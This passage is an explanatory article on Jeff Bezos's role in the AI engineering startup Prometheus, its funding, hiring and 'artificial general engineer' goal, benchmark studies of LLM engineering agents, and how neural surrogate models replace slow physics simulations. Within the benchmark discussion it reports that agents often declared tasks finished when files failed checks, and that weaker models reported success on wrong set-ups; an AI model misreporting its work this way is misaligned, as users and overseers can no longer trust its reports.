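# Jeff Bezos as co-founder of the AI company Prometheus

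## How Bezos went from investor to co-founder

Prometheus is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that builds software for designing, simulating and helping to manufacture physical products, from computer chips to jet engines. Its co-founders and co-chief executives are Jeff Bezos, who founded Amazon and led it until 2021, and Vik Bajaj, a physicist and chemist who earlier helped to start Verily, the life sciences company inside Google's parent, Alphabet. They want to build what they call an "artificial general engineer", a set of AI tools that can do engineering work on any kind of physical product. The company was first called Project Prometheus but had dropped "Project" by June 2026, when Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* (2026) reported its latest investment.

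A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that learns mainly from text, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Prometheus's founders explain their own work largely by contrasting it with LLMs. Computer-aided design (CAD) is software that engineers use to draw and store the exact shape of a part or product, and Bezos has used it as his closest comparison for what Prometheus is making. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run AI models, and it accounts for a large share of the company's spending. Startups pay for such things by selling new shares to investors in funding rounds, usually a small seed round followed by larger ones named by letter (Series A, Series B). The share price in a round implies a valuation, which is a price for the whole company. A post-money valuation includes the money just invested, while a pre-money valuation leaves it out.

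Bezos joined Prometheus as an investor, by his own account, but the press was calling him a founder months before he described the company in any detail.

### Bajaj's incubator

Bajaj had spent years starting ventures inside larger organizations. At Google X, the company's lab for long-shot projects, he worked with Google co-founder Sergey Brin on Wing, a drone delivery system, and on the self-driving car project that later became Waymo, according to eWeek's *Jeff Bezos Unveils AI Startup Project Prometheus*. He co-founded Verily in 2015, then became chief executive of Foresite Labs, an incubator with ties to the investment firm Foresite Capital. Incubators set up young companies and support them until they can operate independently.

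Prometheus seems to have begun as one of the incubator's companies. In *估值410亿美元，贝佐斯打造“物理世界的OpenAI*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark, 宇航猿 (2026) traces it to Foresite Labs in 2024 and gives its first corporate name as FL2024-008 INC. The name looks like a serial number made up of the incubator's initials, the year, and presumably a running count. According to the November 2025 news report *Jeff Bezos reportedly returns to the trenches as co-CEO*, Bajaj had recently left Foresite to start Prometheus.

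Bezos told the journalist David Faber in June 2026, "I started out in late 24 with Vik [Bajaj] as an investor." He called himself "a founding investor" and agreed when Faber suggested that he had contributed much of the first round of capital. CNBC's *Prometheus Co-Founders and Co-CEOs Jeff Bezos and Vik Bajaj Speak* (2026) contains the full interview.

### The offer to Anandkumar and Jenik

The best outside evidence about those early months comes from Reuters, whose reporters saw records of a late 2024 meeting between Bajaj and two people who never joined the company, Anima Anandkumar and her husband, Benedikt Jenik. They discussed a collaboration over dinner at a restaurant in greater Los Angeles. Anandkumar is a professor of computing and mathematical sciences at Caltech who helped pioneer a kind of AI for predicting physical phenomena, and Jenik is an AI infrastructure engineer. AsiaOne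 carried the Reuters report as *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus* (2026).

Anandkumar had worked as a scientist at Amazon, where she attended small AI summits that Bezos hosted. She had also spent five years as a director at Nvidia, the chipmaker. By the time of the dinner, she and Jenik had started their own company.

Bajaj later discussed an offer letter titled "Project Prometheus" with them, and Reuters saw a copy of that too. Anandkumar could be the company's public face, sit on its board and own its scientific vision. Jenik would be a board observer, who normally attends meetings but doesn't vote. Together they could get 35 percent of the company and a combined salary of $1 million a year, rising to $2 million after three months of work. The letter also outlined more than $2 billion in "committed rounds" of financing through Series B, from investors including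 Bezos.

The couple kept building on their own, and their company, Accelerated Understanding, launched in August 2026 with an AI model for physics. The Reuters story ran with the launch, and Prometheus declined to comment. The timing deserves some suspicion, since a young company benefits from publicizing that a Bezos venture once courted its founders. But Reuters had the document, so the terms do not depend on anyone's memory. It remains unclear how close the two sides came to a deal and why the couple continued without one.

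Thirty-five percent is a founder's share, far more than a startup would normally give scientists it was hiring as employees. So when the letter was written, the venture had a name, investors and a financing plan that extended to a Series B, but Bajaj was still looking for someone to lead its science. That is a strange way to start a research company, though less strange for someone who had been running an incubator, where companies are often set up and funded before they have a team.

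The letter's terms, as Reuters describes them, include Bezos among the investors. Bajaj is unlikely to have offered a Caltech professor the job of public face if he already expected Bezos to be his co-chief executive. This fits Bezos's own account that he invested first and took the job later. It is still an inference, since Reuters published only parts of the letter and its date is uncertain, except that it followed the dinner.

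Who founded Prometheus depends on what counts as founding. If it means setting up the company and recruiting for it, the evidence points to Bajaj. If it also includes providing the money that made the company possible from the start, Bezos qualifies too, though "founding investor" describes his role in 2024 more exactly. "Co-founder" has no fixed legal meaning, and startups grant the title by agreement. However, Bajaj told Faber that he and Bezos had both been thinking about the idea for a long time, from different perspectives. If so, Bezos contributed more than money, but only the two of them can confirm that.

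### Becoming co-chief executive

*The New York Times* revealed on November 17, 2025, that Bezos would be co-chief executive of a startup with $6.2 billion in funding, some of it his own. Slashdot's *Bezos Returns To CEO Role With AI Startup Project Prometheus*, a summary of that report, says that Bezos "has founded" the company and describes Bajaj as his co-founder and co-chief executive. Bezos's current titles, co-founder and co-chief executive, were therefore both in use from the first day.

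This was his first formal operating role since he stepped down as Amazon's chief executive in July 2021. He had stayed on as Amazon's executive chairman and owned the rocket company Blue Origin, but Dave Limp ran Blue Origin as chief executive. The sourcing at this stage was thin, and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Jeff Bezos is reportedly becoming a CEO again*, noted that the *Times* had relied on three unnamed people. Bajaj listed himself as a co-founder on LinkedIn, which gave some support from the company's side.

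Bezos moved from investor to chief executive sometime between late 2024 and November 2025, but the exact date is not on record. The offer letter suggests that he did not make the move at the very beginning.

In May 2026, Bezos told the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin that Prometheus was something he "got so excited about that I became the co-CEO" (CNBC, 2026). Three weeks later he told Faber that, as an investor, he had grown more and more impressed by the work's progress and potential, and had decided he "couldn't sit on the sidelines". He described the work as a good kind of grind and called it "type two fun", climbers' slang for an experience, such as climbing a mountain, that is hard to enjoy at the time but pleasant to look back on.

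Bezos's excitement reflects his view that invention is the root of wealth. He told Sorkin that the plow and later the steam engine made everyone richer. On this view, a company that speeds up invention would be about the most valuable thing a person could work on. When Sorkin asked about putting the project inside Amazon or Blue Origin instead, Bezos answered that Prometheus "deserves its own special focus" and that a separate company gives a lot of focus.

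None of this is implausible, and the core of it did not change between May and June. It is also what one would expect a chief executive to say on television, and Bezos gave the June version on the day he announced a new funding round. He did not say which results had impressed him so much, which would help an outsider judge his account. He told Faber that some of the company's simulations had been faster than traditional techniques in internal tests, and that it was premature to say much more.

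### From a leak to a conference stage

Bezos disclosed little about the company for six months after the *Times* report. He said more in an interview with Sorkin on May 20, 2026, on the floor of Blue Origin's rocket factory in Merritt Island, Florida. They had talked mostly about taxes, wealth, *The Washington Post* and space when Sorkin described Prometheus as a company about AI robotics. Bezos corrected him, saying that it had nothing to do with robotics and was building an artificial general engineer. He compared the tools to "a very, very modern version" of CAD but warned that he was oversimplifying. GeekWire (2026) called the short exchange the most detailed public description of the startup up to then.

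On June 11, 2026, Faber interviewed Bezos and Bajaj together at the company's headquarters. Bezos said they had chosen to talk because the story was leaking out and parts of it were wrong. People thought Prometheus was making robots or "world models", AI systems that learn to predict how scenes and spaces behave. He denied that the company was being secretive and said it was "heads down". But he said that a startup that raises so much money makes people curious, and if it leaves a void, they will fill it with nonsense.

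The third appearance was on November 17, 2026, in Menlo Park, California. Bezos and Bajaj spoke for about half an hour at Silicon Valley & The World, the first of the news organization Semafor's annual conferences on technology and world affairs (Semafor, 2026). Bezos repeated that he had been unable to stay on the sidelines, and he made new claims about how fast the tools could finish certain design jobs. When asked whether he would merge Prometheus with Amazon and Blue Origin, he replied, "That's such a funny idea," and added that he did not see it "right now", according to *Such A Funny Idea* (Tiarsmith, 2026).

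Bezos's role was a year old to the day, though a reader of that week's coverage could easily have thought it was new. 宇航猿, for example, presented co-founder and co-chief executive as his "latest title". Semafor itself had reported the role on November 17, 2025, in *Jeff Bezos launching AI startup* (2025), and Bezos had since discussed it twice on national television.

### Two chiefs and a growing staff

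Bezos and Bajaj say they share the work of chief executive instead of dividing it by area, such as product and finance, as co-chief executives often do. Bezos told Faber that they talk several times a day and both take part in practically all of the decisions. "We're both jacks of all trades," he said. When Faber pointed out that Bezos had never shared the top job at Amazon, Bezos agreed but said that he had been a jack of all trades there too, and that a company at this stage needs that.

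Faber then asked Bajaj whether the arrangement was working, and Bezos offered to leave the room so that Bajaj could be candid. Bajaj said he loved working with Bezos, then moved on to the importance of understanding the customer. A joint interview was unlikely to produce a fuller answer. Neither man explained how they settle disagreements.

Bezos and Bajaj have equal titles, but Bajaj probably does more of the daily work. Bezos said in June that Prometheus takes up "the bulk" of his time, but he was also spending a lot of it on Blue Origin and on AI at Amazon.

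Prometheus's staff has grown quickly. The company had nearly 100 employees in November 2025, according to Stocktwits' *Jeff Bezos Returns To An Operating Role As Co-CEO Of AI Startup*, which drew on the *Times* report. Bezos put the number at about 150 in June 2026. 宇航猿 gives about 250 for November 2026 but names no source, so that figure is less reliable than the June one, which a chief executive gave on the record. If it is right, the company added about twice as many people in the five months after June as in the seven months before. Bezos declined to give Faber a target, saying headcount was "more of an output" of what the data, engineering and research work turned out to need.

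The best-known recruit is Kyle Kosic, a founding member of Elon Musk's AI company xAI who had also worked at OpenAI. Observer's *Jeff Bezos Is Quietly Building an A.I. Dream Team at Project Prometheus* reported his move, citing the *Financial Times*. According to 宇航猿, Kosic led the construction of xAI's giant supercomputer, Colossus, and is in charge of computing infrastructure at Prometheus. That is one of the central jobs at a startup that spends so heavily on compute.

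杨 reports in *贝索斯AI创业公司Prometheus完成120亿美元融资，估值达410亿美元*, an article on the June funding round, that other AI researchers came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. 宇航猿 adds Meta and Microsoft, and describes a second group with a background in making things. It includes veterans of aerospace, chemistry, materials, marine and energy engineering, an engineer who worked on NASA's Mars helicopter, and people from Waymo, the game-engine side of Epic Games and the advanced technology arm of the Red Bull Formula One team. Bajaj told Faber that the company mixed the two groups because people who build things would use the tools themselves, and can teach the AI researchers which problems matter most and how to judge a solution.

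The advisers 宇航猿 lists include the chief scientist for the US Army's ground systems and Chase Johnson, a former lawyer at the defense company Anduril. 宇航猿 takes their involvement as a sign that Prometheus intends to move into defense manufacturing. That may be right, but two advisers are weak evidence for it.

By November 2025 Prometheus had also brought in talent by acquiring General Agents, a small AI laboratory whose co-founder Sherjil Ozair had been a researcher at DeepMind and Tesla. General Agents worked on AI agents that operate a computer in real time, as a person would. 宇航猿 does not say why Prometheus wanted this technology, but one possible use is in engineering. Engineers do much of their work in CAD and simulation programs, and an agent that could run those programs directly would save them many hours of setup.

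The company has offices in San Francisco, London and Zurich. 宇航猿 reports that in August 2026 Prometheus also leased about 9,300 square meters (100,000 square feet) of the former American Steel industrial site in West Oakland, across the bay from San Francisco, and chose the building for its high-amperage industrial power. Writing software alone requires little of that power, but heavy machinery, test equipment or dense racks of computers would need it. Any of these would suit a company that has to test whether its designs work when built.

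## What the "artificial general engineer" is meant to do

Bezos described the artificial general engineer to Faber as "a set of tools that could actually do engineering", something people have dreamed of for decades. In the same CNBC interview, Bajaj said it would let engineers turn their ideas into reality much more quickly. Tools that do engineering could take a written request and return a finished design, while tools for engineers would speed up people who still make the decisions. Axios wrote that Prometheus seemed like both a replacement for human engineers and a copilot for them.

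The founders may not need to choose, since one tool could finish a simple part alone and only assist on a jet engine. But the difference matters for judging their claims, because a tool that makes one step a hundred times faster and leaves the others unchanged may barely shorten the whole job. Bajaj says AI can now treat the entire path from design to manufacturing as a single "end-to-end" problem.

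### One valve from request to factory

According to 宇航猿, Bezos says the tools can already design products such as valves in 12 hours. A rocket company, for example, might need a valve to control the flow of a very cold propellant.

An engineer starts with the requirements: the fluid, its pressure and temperature, how fast the valve must open, how much it may leak, what it may weigh and how many times it must open and close before it wears out. Customers rarely know all of this at first, so the engineer has to ask. 宇航猿 reports that in an internal test on a different product, Prometheus's system drafted the requirements from a one-sentence prompt and asked the engineer when the intent was unclear. The founders have not explained how the system decides when to ask and when to fill a gap itself. A wrong guess about a valve's leak rate could invalidate the design work that follows.

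The next step is to choose a concept, or basic layout. A ball valve turns a drilled ball inside the pipe, a butterfly valve turns a flat disc, and a poppet valve lifts a plug off its seat. Engineers choose between such layouts using experience and rough calculation, often in an afternoon, and then work with that choice for years. In the same internal test, the system compared several layouts before choosing one. Whether it can devise a good layout that no engineer has used before is still an open question, and an important one because the company puts so much emphasis on invention.

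The engineer then draws the exact shape in CAD, with every wall thickness and tolerance (how far a dimension may differ from its target). Bajaj told Faber that today's tools descend from drafting and that there are probably better ways to design things and interact with designs. He did not describe one, and Prometheus has not disclosed whether its tools produce an ordinary CAD file that a colleague can open and edit. With such a file, an engineer could thicken one wall by a millimeter without running the whole AI system again and getting back a slightly different valve.

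The engineer simulates the shape to find out whether it would work. Numerical simulation divides the valve and the fluid into many small pieces and approximately solves the equations of physics for each one. Someone must first choose the pieces, enter the material properties and specify the pressures and temperatures at the edges. Setting up a single simulation often takes days to weeks, according to 宇航猿's account of the November talk. Physical effects also interact. Cold shrinks the valve's seat, which changes the gap and therefore how much the valve leaks. Bajaj made the same point about the radio module in a phone, whose designers have to account for heat, mechanics and electromagnetism together.

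Prometheus has said the most about this step. Bezos told Faber that going faster requires simulating all the physics, and even the manufacturing processes, inside a computer. 宇航猿 describes the underlying technology as surrogate models, which are fast learned imitations of slow simulations, and a unified multiphysics model, which covers several kinds of physics at once. The company has not published how large the errors are or which kinds of physics the model handles.

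A workshop then makes a few prototypes, and engineers pressurize, freeze and cycle them until something fails, then change the drawing and try again. Bajaj said that proving a jet engine design works usually takes years of building prototypes. Axios reported that Prometheus is concentrating on work before production, such as prototyping. The founders hope better predictions will reduce the number of prototypes needed, but they haven't said by how much, or who would run the remaining tests. Some tests will still be necessary because, as 宇航猿 notes, a mistake that wastes a few minutes of a chatbot user's time could make a valve burst under pressure.

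The last step is a manufacturing plan. Someone decides whether to cast the valve's body or mill it from a block, in what order to make the cuts, how to hold the part during each one and how to inspect the result. Engineers often discover at this stage that a drill can't reach a hole, and have to revise the design. Bajaj wants tools that make designs manufacturable from the beginning, which could save a lot of time even if the simulations got no faster. The founders have disclosed less about this step than about the others. They have not named the manufacturing processes that their tools cover so far, or said whether the tools would write the instructions for the machines.

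Bezos calls the full circuit, from an idea to production in volume, the "dream-build loop".

### What the founders rule out

Bezos has had to correct the belief that Prometheus builds robots. GeekWire traced that belief partly to reporters who had studied the LinkedIn profiles of Prometheus's hires. He acknowledged to Axios that customers could use the tools to design robots and factories.

He has denied that the company is making world models. Such models predict what a scene will do next, which helps a robot pick up a cup, but the valve's designer needs to know the stress at one corner inside the metal, which no camera can show. Bajaj told Faber that understanding how an object works on the inside means understanding "three-dimensional forces and fields and how they change over time". The two kinds of model may share some methods, but an engineer would reject a prediction that only looked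 right.

Faber also asked whether success for Prometheus would kill AutoCAD, the drafting program. Bajaj said no, because CAD systems are the system of record for big products such as airplanes and jet engines. They hold the version of the design that everyone treats as authoritative, including the factory and the people who repair the product 20 years later. But Bajaj was describing products that exist today, and he went on to say that the next generation of inventions requires reimagining the process from end to end. In the short run, Prometheus's tools will still have to read from CAD systems and write back to them, at least for large customers.

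### Gymnasts, physicists and small ovens

In June, Faber suggested to Bezos that LLMs are improving so quickly that one of them might reach Prometheus's goal first. Bezos replied that LLMs are good at knowledge work, including coding and mathematics, but that engineering operates at a different level of detail. He said he could read a thousand books on gymnastics and still be a bad gymnast. According to 宇航猿, he said in November that if six great physicists, including Newton, Einstein and Maxwell, were locked in a room and asked to build a small oven, they would probably have no idea how to start.

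Bezos uses the gymnast example to argue that text is the wrong way to learn a physical skill, and the oven example to argue that theory leaves out most of what a builder needs to know.

Skill at theory would not be enough to refute Bezos, who had already acknowledged in June that LLMs are good at mathematics. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) assesses how well AI agents solve theoretical physics problems on their own, but even a perfect score would not show that they could get the oven built, and much of the work on a valve is deciding what the problem is.

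Proteins are a more awkward case for him. A protein works by its shape and the forces between its atoms, and researchers usually design new proteins with specialized biology models. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI's general-purpose models designed proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. So a model trained largely on text designed physical objects that worked, although specialized models supplied some of the sequences and helped choose the candidates.

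UA.News (2026) reports in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* that about 11 percent of the designs bound their targets. That rate is useful in a laboratory, where researchers can make many candidates and discard most of them, but nobody can develop jet engines that way. The protein result therefore weakens the claim that LLMs cannot work with shapes and forces, but it doesn't show whether they can do so reliably enough for a product where each failed attempt is expensive.

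Bajaj has also argued that specialization is becoming unavoidable even among language models. His example was Anthropic, whose lead in coding he attributed to intense focus. But Claude is a general LLM that Anthropic trained heavily on code, not a separate kind of model for programming. If the same method worked for engineering, an existing laboratory could use it, and Prometheus's advantage would have to come from its data instead of its approach. Bezos seems to partly accept this. When Faber pressed him, he moved quickly from gymnastics to training data, saying that models need "the right kinds of data" and that Prometheus has to create its own.

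### Language models that run the simulations

The argument so far has compared a model that learned from text with a model that learned physics. A third option is an LLM that uses ordinary engineering software, much as a human engineer does, and leaves the physics to the simulation program.

*AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (Starostina, Hermann and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having GPT-6 Astra redesign a magnesium stent, a small mesh tube that a surgeon expands with a balloon to hold an artery open. Expanding it strains the metal most at the bends of its zigzag struts. The agent had to lower that strain without making the open stent narrower, letting it shorten more, or using more metal. It could change about 1,650 values in the CAD model, from overall proportions to small bumps on the edge of each bend, but it had only 15 simulations of about two hours each, including one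 of the original design. A program built, meshed and simulated each design the agent submitted, and the agent analyzed the full results with code it wrote.

The agent cut the strain measure by 32 percent for $19 of LLM use. Tosca, an industrial program for optimizing shapes, improved the original by a tenth on the same budget and then stopped improving. The agent did better because the LLM could change the proportions of the whole stent, while Tosca refines a design by moving points on the part's surface in small steps. When the researchers gave Tosca a design that the agent had already reworked, it refined that design well.

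One of the follow-up tests bears directly on the gymnast comparison. The researchers shuffled the results between bends, so that the agent received real strain values attached to the wrong places. The agent then predicted the highest strains where the shuffled numbers put them, and it stopped aiming its changes at the bends that were actually most strained. So although its first idea came from what it had read about stents, it then worked from the simulator's feedback rather than from reading alone, roughly as a gymnast does in the gym.

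This result calls for caution because the headline figure comes from one clean run on one part. Starostina and colleagues also checked an earlier design, which was 25 percent better on the original measure, in a more detailed simulation that the agent had not used. There the advantage shrank to 14 percent, though the most damaged spot had 63 percent less damage. Both checks were computer simulations, not tests on metal. People also did much of the preparation. They defined which features of the stent could change, and they wrote the simulation set-up because weaker LLMs accepted wrong set-ups and reported success. Writing that set-up takes days to weeks in ordinary engineering, and Prometheus would go beyond this experiment if it could automate the step reliably.

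LLM agents do less well on broader tests. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,301 tasks in 26 professional programs for mechanical design, simulation, machining, buildings, electronics and 3D graphics. The agents work in the real software, and checking programs then reopen the files to check the dimensions, connections and simulated quantities. Most tasks are all or nothing, so a part with one wrong dimension scores zero, but design optimization tasks give partial credit for quality. Seven models attempted a sample of 306 tasks, and the best scored 44.7 out of 100. Only 3.6 percent of runs succeeded on tasks that required passing work between several programs.

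The second number is more worrying for anyone who hopes to have an LLM do all the work on the valve, since that work involves several programs. But the test was harsh in ways that have little to do with engineering. Agents had a limited number of turns and could see only the latest 15, so they could lose track of decisions they had made early in a long job. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones, so the best score is probably now higher than 44.7. The way the agents failed may be harder to fix. Gao and colleagues found that in most failed runs the agent either ran out of turns or declared that it had finished when the files did not pass the checks. That false confidence, which Starostina and colleagues also found in weaker models, is one of the worst faults a valve designer can have.

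Other researchers have built tests for parts of the engineering loop. *CADWorld* (2026) has 200 tasks in which an agent operates CAD software on the screen, across 11 kinds of mechanical engineering work, including manufacturing, inspection and documentation. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) introduces Hephaestus-CCX, a benchmark of 50 cases in which the agent receives an engineering brief and must return a complete assembly. A simulation program then checks whether the assembly meets its physical requirements. *Can It Actually Work?* (2026) introduces FunCADBench, which starts one step earlier, with a vague request for a mechanism from one of 46 families. The agent has to work out what the request implies and produce a mechanism that works in simulation.

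FunCADBench also reports that agents relied mainly on CAD code and simulation results and seldom looked at pictures of their designs. This complicates Bajaj's remark that nobody builds a bridge or a jet engine "through words alone". An LLM does not need to think in shapes if it can write one program that draws a shape and another that measures it. This may be a clumsy way to design a valve, but it lets text models work with geometry, a possibility the gymnast comparison leaves out.

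All four benchmarks judge files and simulations, and none tests how the agent handles a faulty physical prototype. Researchers have gone further in 3D printing. *Mechanical Engineering Skills* (2026), which describes an open library of instructions for engineering agents, cites work in that field that runs from design to flight. It also notes that early studies found general models helpful from design through to manufacture, but people had to catch their errors.

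Prometheus may be using the middle route. It acquired General Agents, a laboratory that had trained its computer-operating agent, Ace, on more than a million tasks. Sacra's *Project Prometheus*, an analyst's profile, infers that such an agent could move data between CAD and simulation programs, queue simulation jobs and write the documentation. The company has not confirmed this, but it would make sense, because general agents did badly in *EngiWorld* when a job crossed from one program to another. It would also make the distinction that Bezos draws less clear, because the finished system might be a language model that uses Prometheus's physics models as tools.

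The strong version of Bezos's argument, that LLMs cannot do engineering, already looks wrong, at least for parts where people have prepared the problem. A weaker version holds up better, which is that LLMs still need an outside source for the physics, and that a company with faster and broader physics models would have something valuable to sell for use with LLMs.

### How general is "general"?

The founders want to cover a very wide range of products. Bezos has talked about jet engines, chips and the lithography machines that make chips, and suggested that data centers could benefit too. *Jeff Bezos raises $12B for AI that builds things* (Hoffman, 2026) gives the range as skyscrapers to smartphones. *Bezos's Prometheus raises $12B at $41B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds drug discovery, though when Faber raised the drug industry as a possible beneficiary, Bajaj answered about the physical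 economy in general.

Bezos told Faber this is hard because there are "literally thousands" of manufacturing processes, including hundreds of kinds of welding alone, as well as stamping, forging, casting, 3D printing, milling and lithography. Faber asked whether a company of 150 people shouldn't pick a handful. Bezos said that it could prioritize to some degree, but that any complex object requires a surprising number of processes. Bajaj gave the example of the iPhone, which combines casting, a technique from the Bronze Age, with methods only a few years old.

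That answer is fair for a phone but less convincing for a valve, which a company could design and make very well with three or four processes. Starting with simple parts would also let Prometheus test how much of what its models learn from one product applies to the next.

宇航猿 quotes an unnamed early core researcher at Prometheus as saying that the breadth of engineering is daunting and that there is no such thing as "one general engineer". The quotation deserves caution because it is at least secondhand, and 宇航猿 says only that the researcher was speaking to "the media", without identifying the outlet or the date. The doubt is still reasonable. Human engineers specialize for good reasons, and a person who designs excellent valves would not normally try to design an analog chip.

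Some parts of the work should generalize better than others. Heat flows through a valve and an engine blade according to the same equations, so a model that has learned heat flow on one shape may be able to predict it on another. Manufacturing knowledge transfers less well. A foundry has to account for how metal shrinks as it cools, and a machine shop for whether the cutter can reach each surface, and understanding one of these problems helps very little with the other. If "general" means a single model that has mastered everything, the researcher is probably right for now. The goal is more believable if it means a set of tools that share a core of physics and add specialized knowledge for each process. Both founders describe it as "a set of tools", which is less ambitious than the name suggests.

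### What rivals sell

Most of Prometheus's rivals have chosen a smaller part of the loop. Neural Concept, a Swiss company that 宇航猿 lists among the competitors, sells software that learns from a manufacturer's past simulations to predict how a new shape will perform, so engineers can try many shapes without running a full simulation each time. PhysicsX, in London, also builds AI models that predict simulation results, and offers manufacturers a platform for training and using them. Both companies focus mainly on the simulation step, while the customer's engineers still set the requirements, choose the concept and run the tests. This narrower role makes the products easier to check, because an engineer can compare a prediction with a full simulation.

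P-1 AI, another company on 宇航猿's list, is closer to Prometheus in ambition. When it introduced itself in 2025, it used the phrase "engineering AGI", which is similar to Bezos's "artificial general engineer". Its product is an AI agent called Archie, which is supposed to work as a junior member of an engineering team. P-1 AI began with cooling systems for data centers and planned to move on to more complicated products. This approach to breadth is the opposite of Prometheus's, at least as Bezos describes it, and has the advantage that customers can tell fairly soon whether Archie is good at cooling systems.

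Periodic Labs often comes up in the same coverage, but it competes less directly with Prometheus because it combines AI with robotic laboratories to discover new materials. A better alloy would help the valve's designer but wouldn't replace any step of the design. Bezos has personally invested in Periodic Labs.

The established software makers start instead with the programs that engineers already use. In 2025 Autodesk, which makes AutoCAD, announced AI models called "neural CAD" that generate editable CAD geometry from a written prompt or a sketch. Dassault Systèmes owns the CAD programs CATIA and SolidWorks, as well as Tosca and Abaqus, the program that ran the stent simulations. If CAD remains the system of record for large products, as Bajaj expects, Prometheus's tools will need to open these companies' files.

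## How AI models can replace slow physics simulations

An engineer who wants to compare a hundred versions of a valve has to simulate each one, and a detailed simulation can take hours. Bezos's plan for a faster dream-build loop depends on shortening that step.

宇航猿 reports that Prometheus uses surrogate models and a unified multiphysics model, but the company has not published its architecture. Bajaj told CNBC that the work had required the company "to develop new approaches", which could mean a variation on published methods or something quite different. Published research is still the best guide to what such models can do and where they tend to fail.

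### Cells and equations

Suppose that cold propellant keeps the inside of a valve's wall at −180°C while the outside stays at 20°C, and an engineer wants to know the temperatures in between. A numerical simulation divides the wall into cells, here just three. Once the temperatures have settled, each cell gains as much heat as it loses, which in a uniform wall makes its temperature the average of its two neighbors'. The program starts with a guess, say 20°C everywhere, then goes through the cells in order, replacing each temperature with the average of its neighbors'. The first becomes −80°C (the average of −180 and 20), the second −30°C and the third −5°C. Each further round brings the temperatures closer to −130, −80 and −30°C, where every cell is the average of its neighbors.

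Simulating a real valve takes far more cells, because the temperature also varies along and around the wall. Moving fluid is even harder to simulate, because the flow and the pressure depend on each other. The program has to solve an approximate version of the equations, correct it and start again, often thousands of times.

In *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, Huang and Stuart (2026) simulated the air around cars with OpenFOAM, an open-source program that many industrial engineers use. Their most detailed version divided the air around each car into about 22 million cells and ran 7,000 rounds of calculation, which took 256 processor cores an hour and 47 minutes. Even this version computed only the average flow and used an approximate formula for the turbulence. Some simulations need much more computing time, such as one in the lecture slides *Scaling Path for Neural Simulators* that took 61,000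 CPU-hours, or about seven years on a single core.

Engineers can get an answer sooner if they accept a rougher one. When Huang and Stuart stopped the detailed car simulation after 2,000 rounds, it took 31 minutes, and the pressures on the car's surface were off by 12 percent on average. A coarser version with 3 million cells took 15 minutes on only 32 cores and was off by 18 percent. Because a simulation's speed depends on how accurate it has to be, it is easy to exaggerate how much faster an AI model is.

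### Learning from solved cases

A surrogate model skips the rounds of correction. Its developers first run the slow simulation on many shapes or conditions and store the answers. They then train a neural network, a long formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters, to produce the answer directly from a description of the shape or conditions.

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is, called the loss. Huang and Stuart use the average relative error, which for $n$ solved cases is

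$$\text{loss}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\lVert u_j-G_\theta(a_j)\rVert}{\lVert u_j\rVert}$$

Here $a_j$ describes case $j$, including its shape and conditions, $u_j$ is the simulation's result, and $G_\theta(a_j)$ is the prediction of the network with parameters $\theta$. The double bars denote the overall size of a field, for example the sum of its absolute values at every point. Suppose the simulation gives pressures of 100, 50 and 50 at three points and the network predicts 90, 55 and 50. The absolute differences add up to 15 and the simulated pressures to 200, so the error is 7.5 percent. The training program calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower it, and repeats this many times.

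The loss measures how far the surrogate's predictions are from the simulation's results, not from measurements of a real valve or car. If the simulation models turbulence poorly, a surrogate trained only on it will reproduce the error. The loss is also an average, so it can be low even when a few predictions are badly wrong.

Adding training simulations reduces a surrogate's error, but each addition helps less. In another of Huang and Stuart's tests, a surrogate predicted the pressure of fluid seeping through ground that was ten times more permeable in some places than in others. Going from 1,000 training simulations to 8,000 cut the error from 0.92 percent to 0.49 percent. At the rate they measured, halving the error takes about ten times as many simulations. Larger networks also reduced the error a little, until it leveled off near half a percent. A conventional solver can usually reduce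 its error below such a level by using smaller cells.

### Inside a neural operator

An ordinary neural network turns one fixed-length list of numbers into another, so a network trained on one grid may be useless on a finer one. A neural operator learns to map one whole field to another, such as a car's shape to the pressure on every part of its surface. Anima Anandkumar, whom Bajaj had once tried to recruit, pioneered the method with colleagues. The reasoning, quoted in Caltech's *Extending AI Architectures to Address Continuous Scientific Problems*, is that a network should approximate the physical world everywhere and not "only at a few points".

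The best-known version is the Fourier neural operator. It first turns the input at each point into a longer list of numbers, called channels, of which Huang and Stuart used 64. The field then passes through several layers, four to six in their tests, and a final step converts the channels into the requested answer. Leaving out one correction term, a layer looks like this:

$$g_{\text{new}} = g + \sigma\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(R\cdot\mathcal{F}g) + Wg + b\big)$$

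Here $g$ is the field entering the layer, with all its channels. The Fourier transform, $\mathcal{F}$, rewrites the field as a sum of waves, from long ones that stretch across the whole object to short ripples. $R$ discards the short waves and multiplies each of the longer ones by a table of learned numbers, which also mixes the channels. The inverse transform, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$, adds the waves back together into a field.

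Long waves are useful because a change in one place often affects the whole object. If an engineer narrows a valve's inlet, the pressure changes at the outlet too. In the three-cell wall, the effect of the cold side had to pass from neighbor to neighbor over repeated rounds, but a wave covers every point and can carry the effect across in one step.

The term $Wg + b$ works on each point separately, using learned numbers $W$ and $b$, and recovers some of the local detail that the long waves leave out. The function $\sigma$ makes the layer nonlinear, so doubling the input need not double the output. Without it, any number of layers would reduce to one proportional rule, which fluids don't follow. The layer then adds its result to the original $g$, so it only has to learn a correction, which makes deep networks easier to train. The term left out of the formula measures how steeply the field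 changes around each point. Huang and Stuart added it to help with sharp edges.

The learned numbers in $R$ apply to waves rather than grid cells, so the same network can run on a coarse or a fine grid. A designer can use it to get rough answers early and detailed ones later. The detailed answers may still be wrong, because the network may never have learned the small details.

### Heat, stress and flow together

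The effects in the valve form a loop because the flow cools and shrinks the seat, which in turn changes the flow. Engineers usually handle such a loop by running one program for the flow and another for the metal, passing results back and forth until they agree. Each exchange requires more computing, and the programs often use different cells, so someone has to convert the results from one set of cells to the other.

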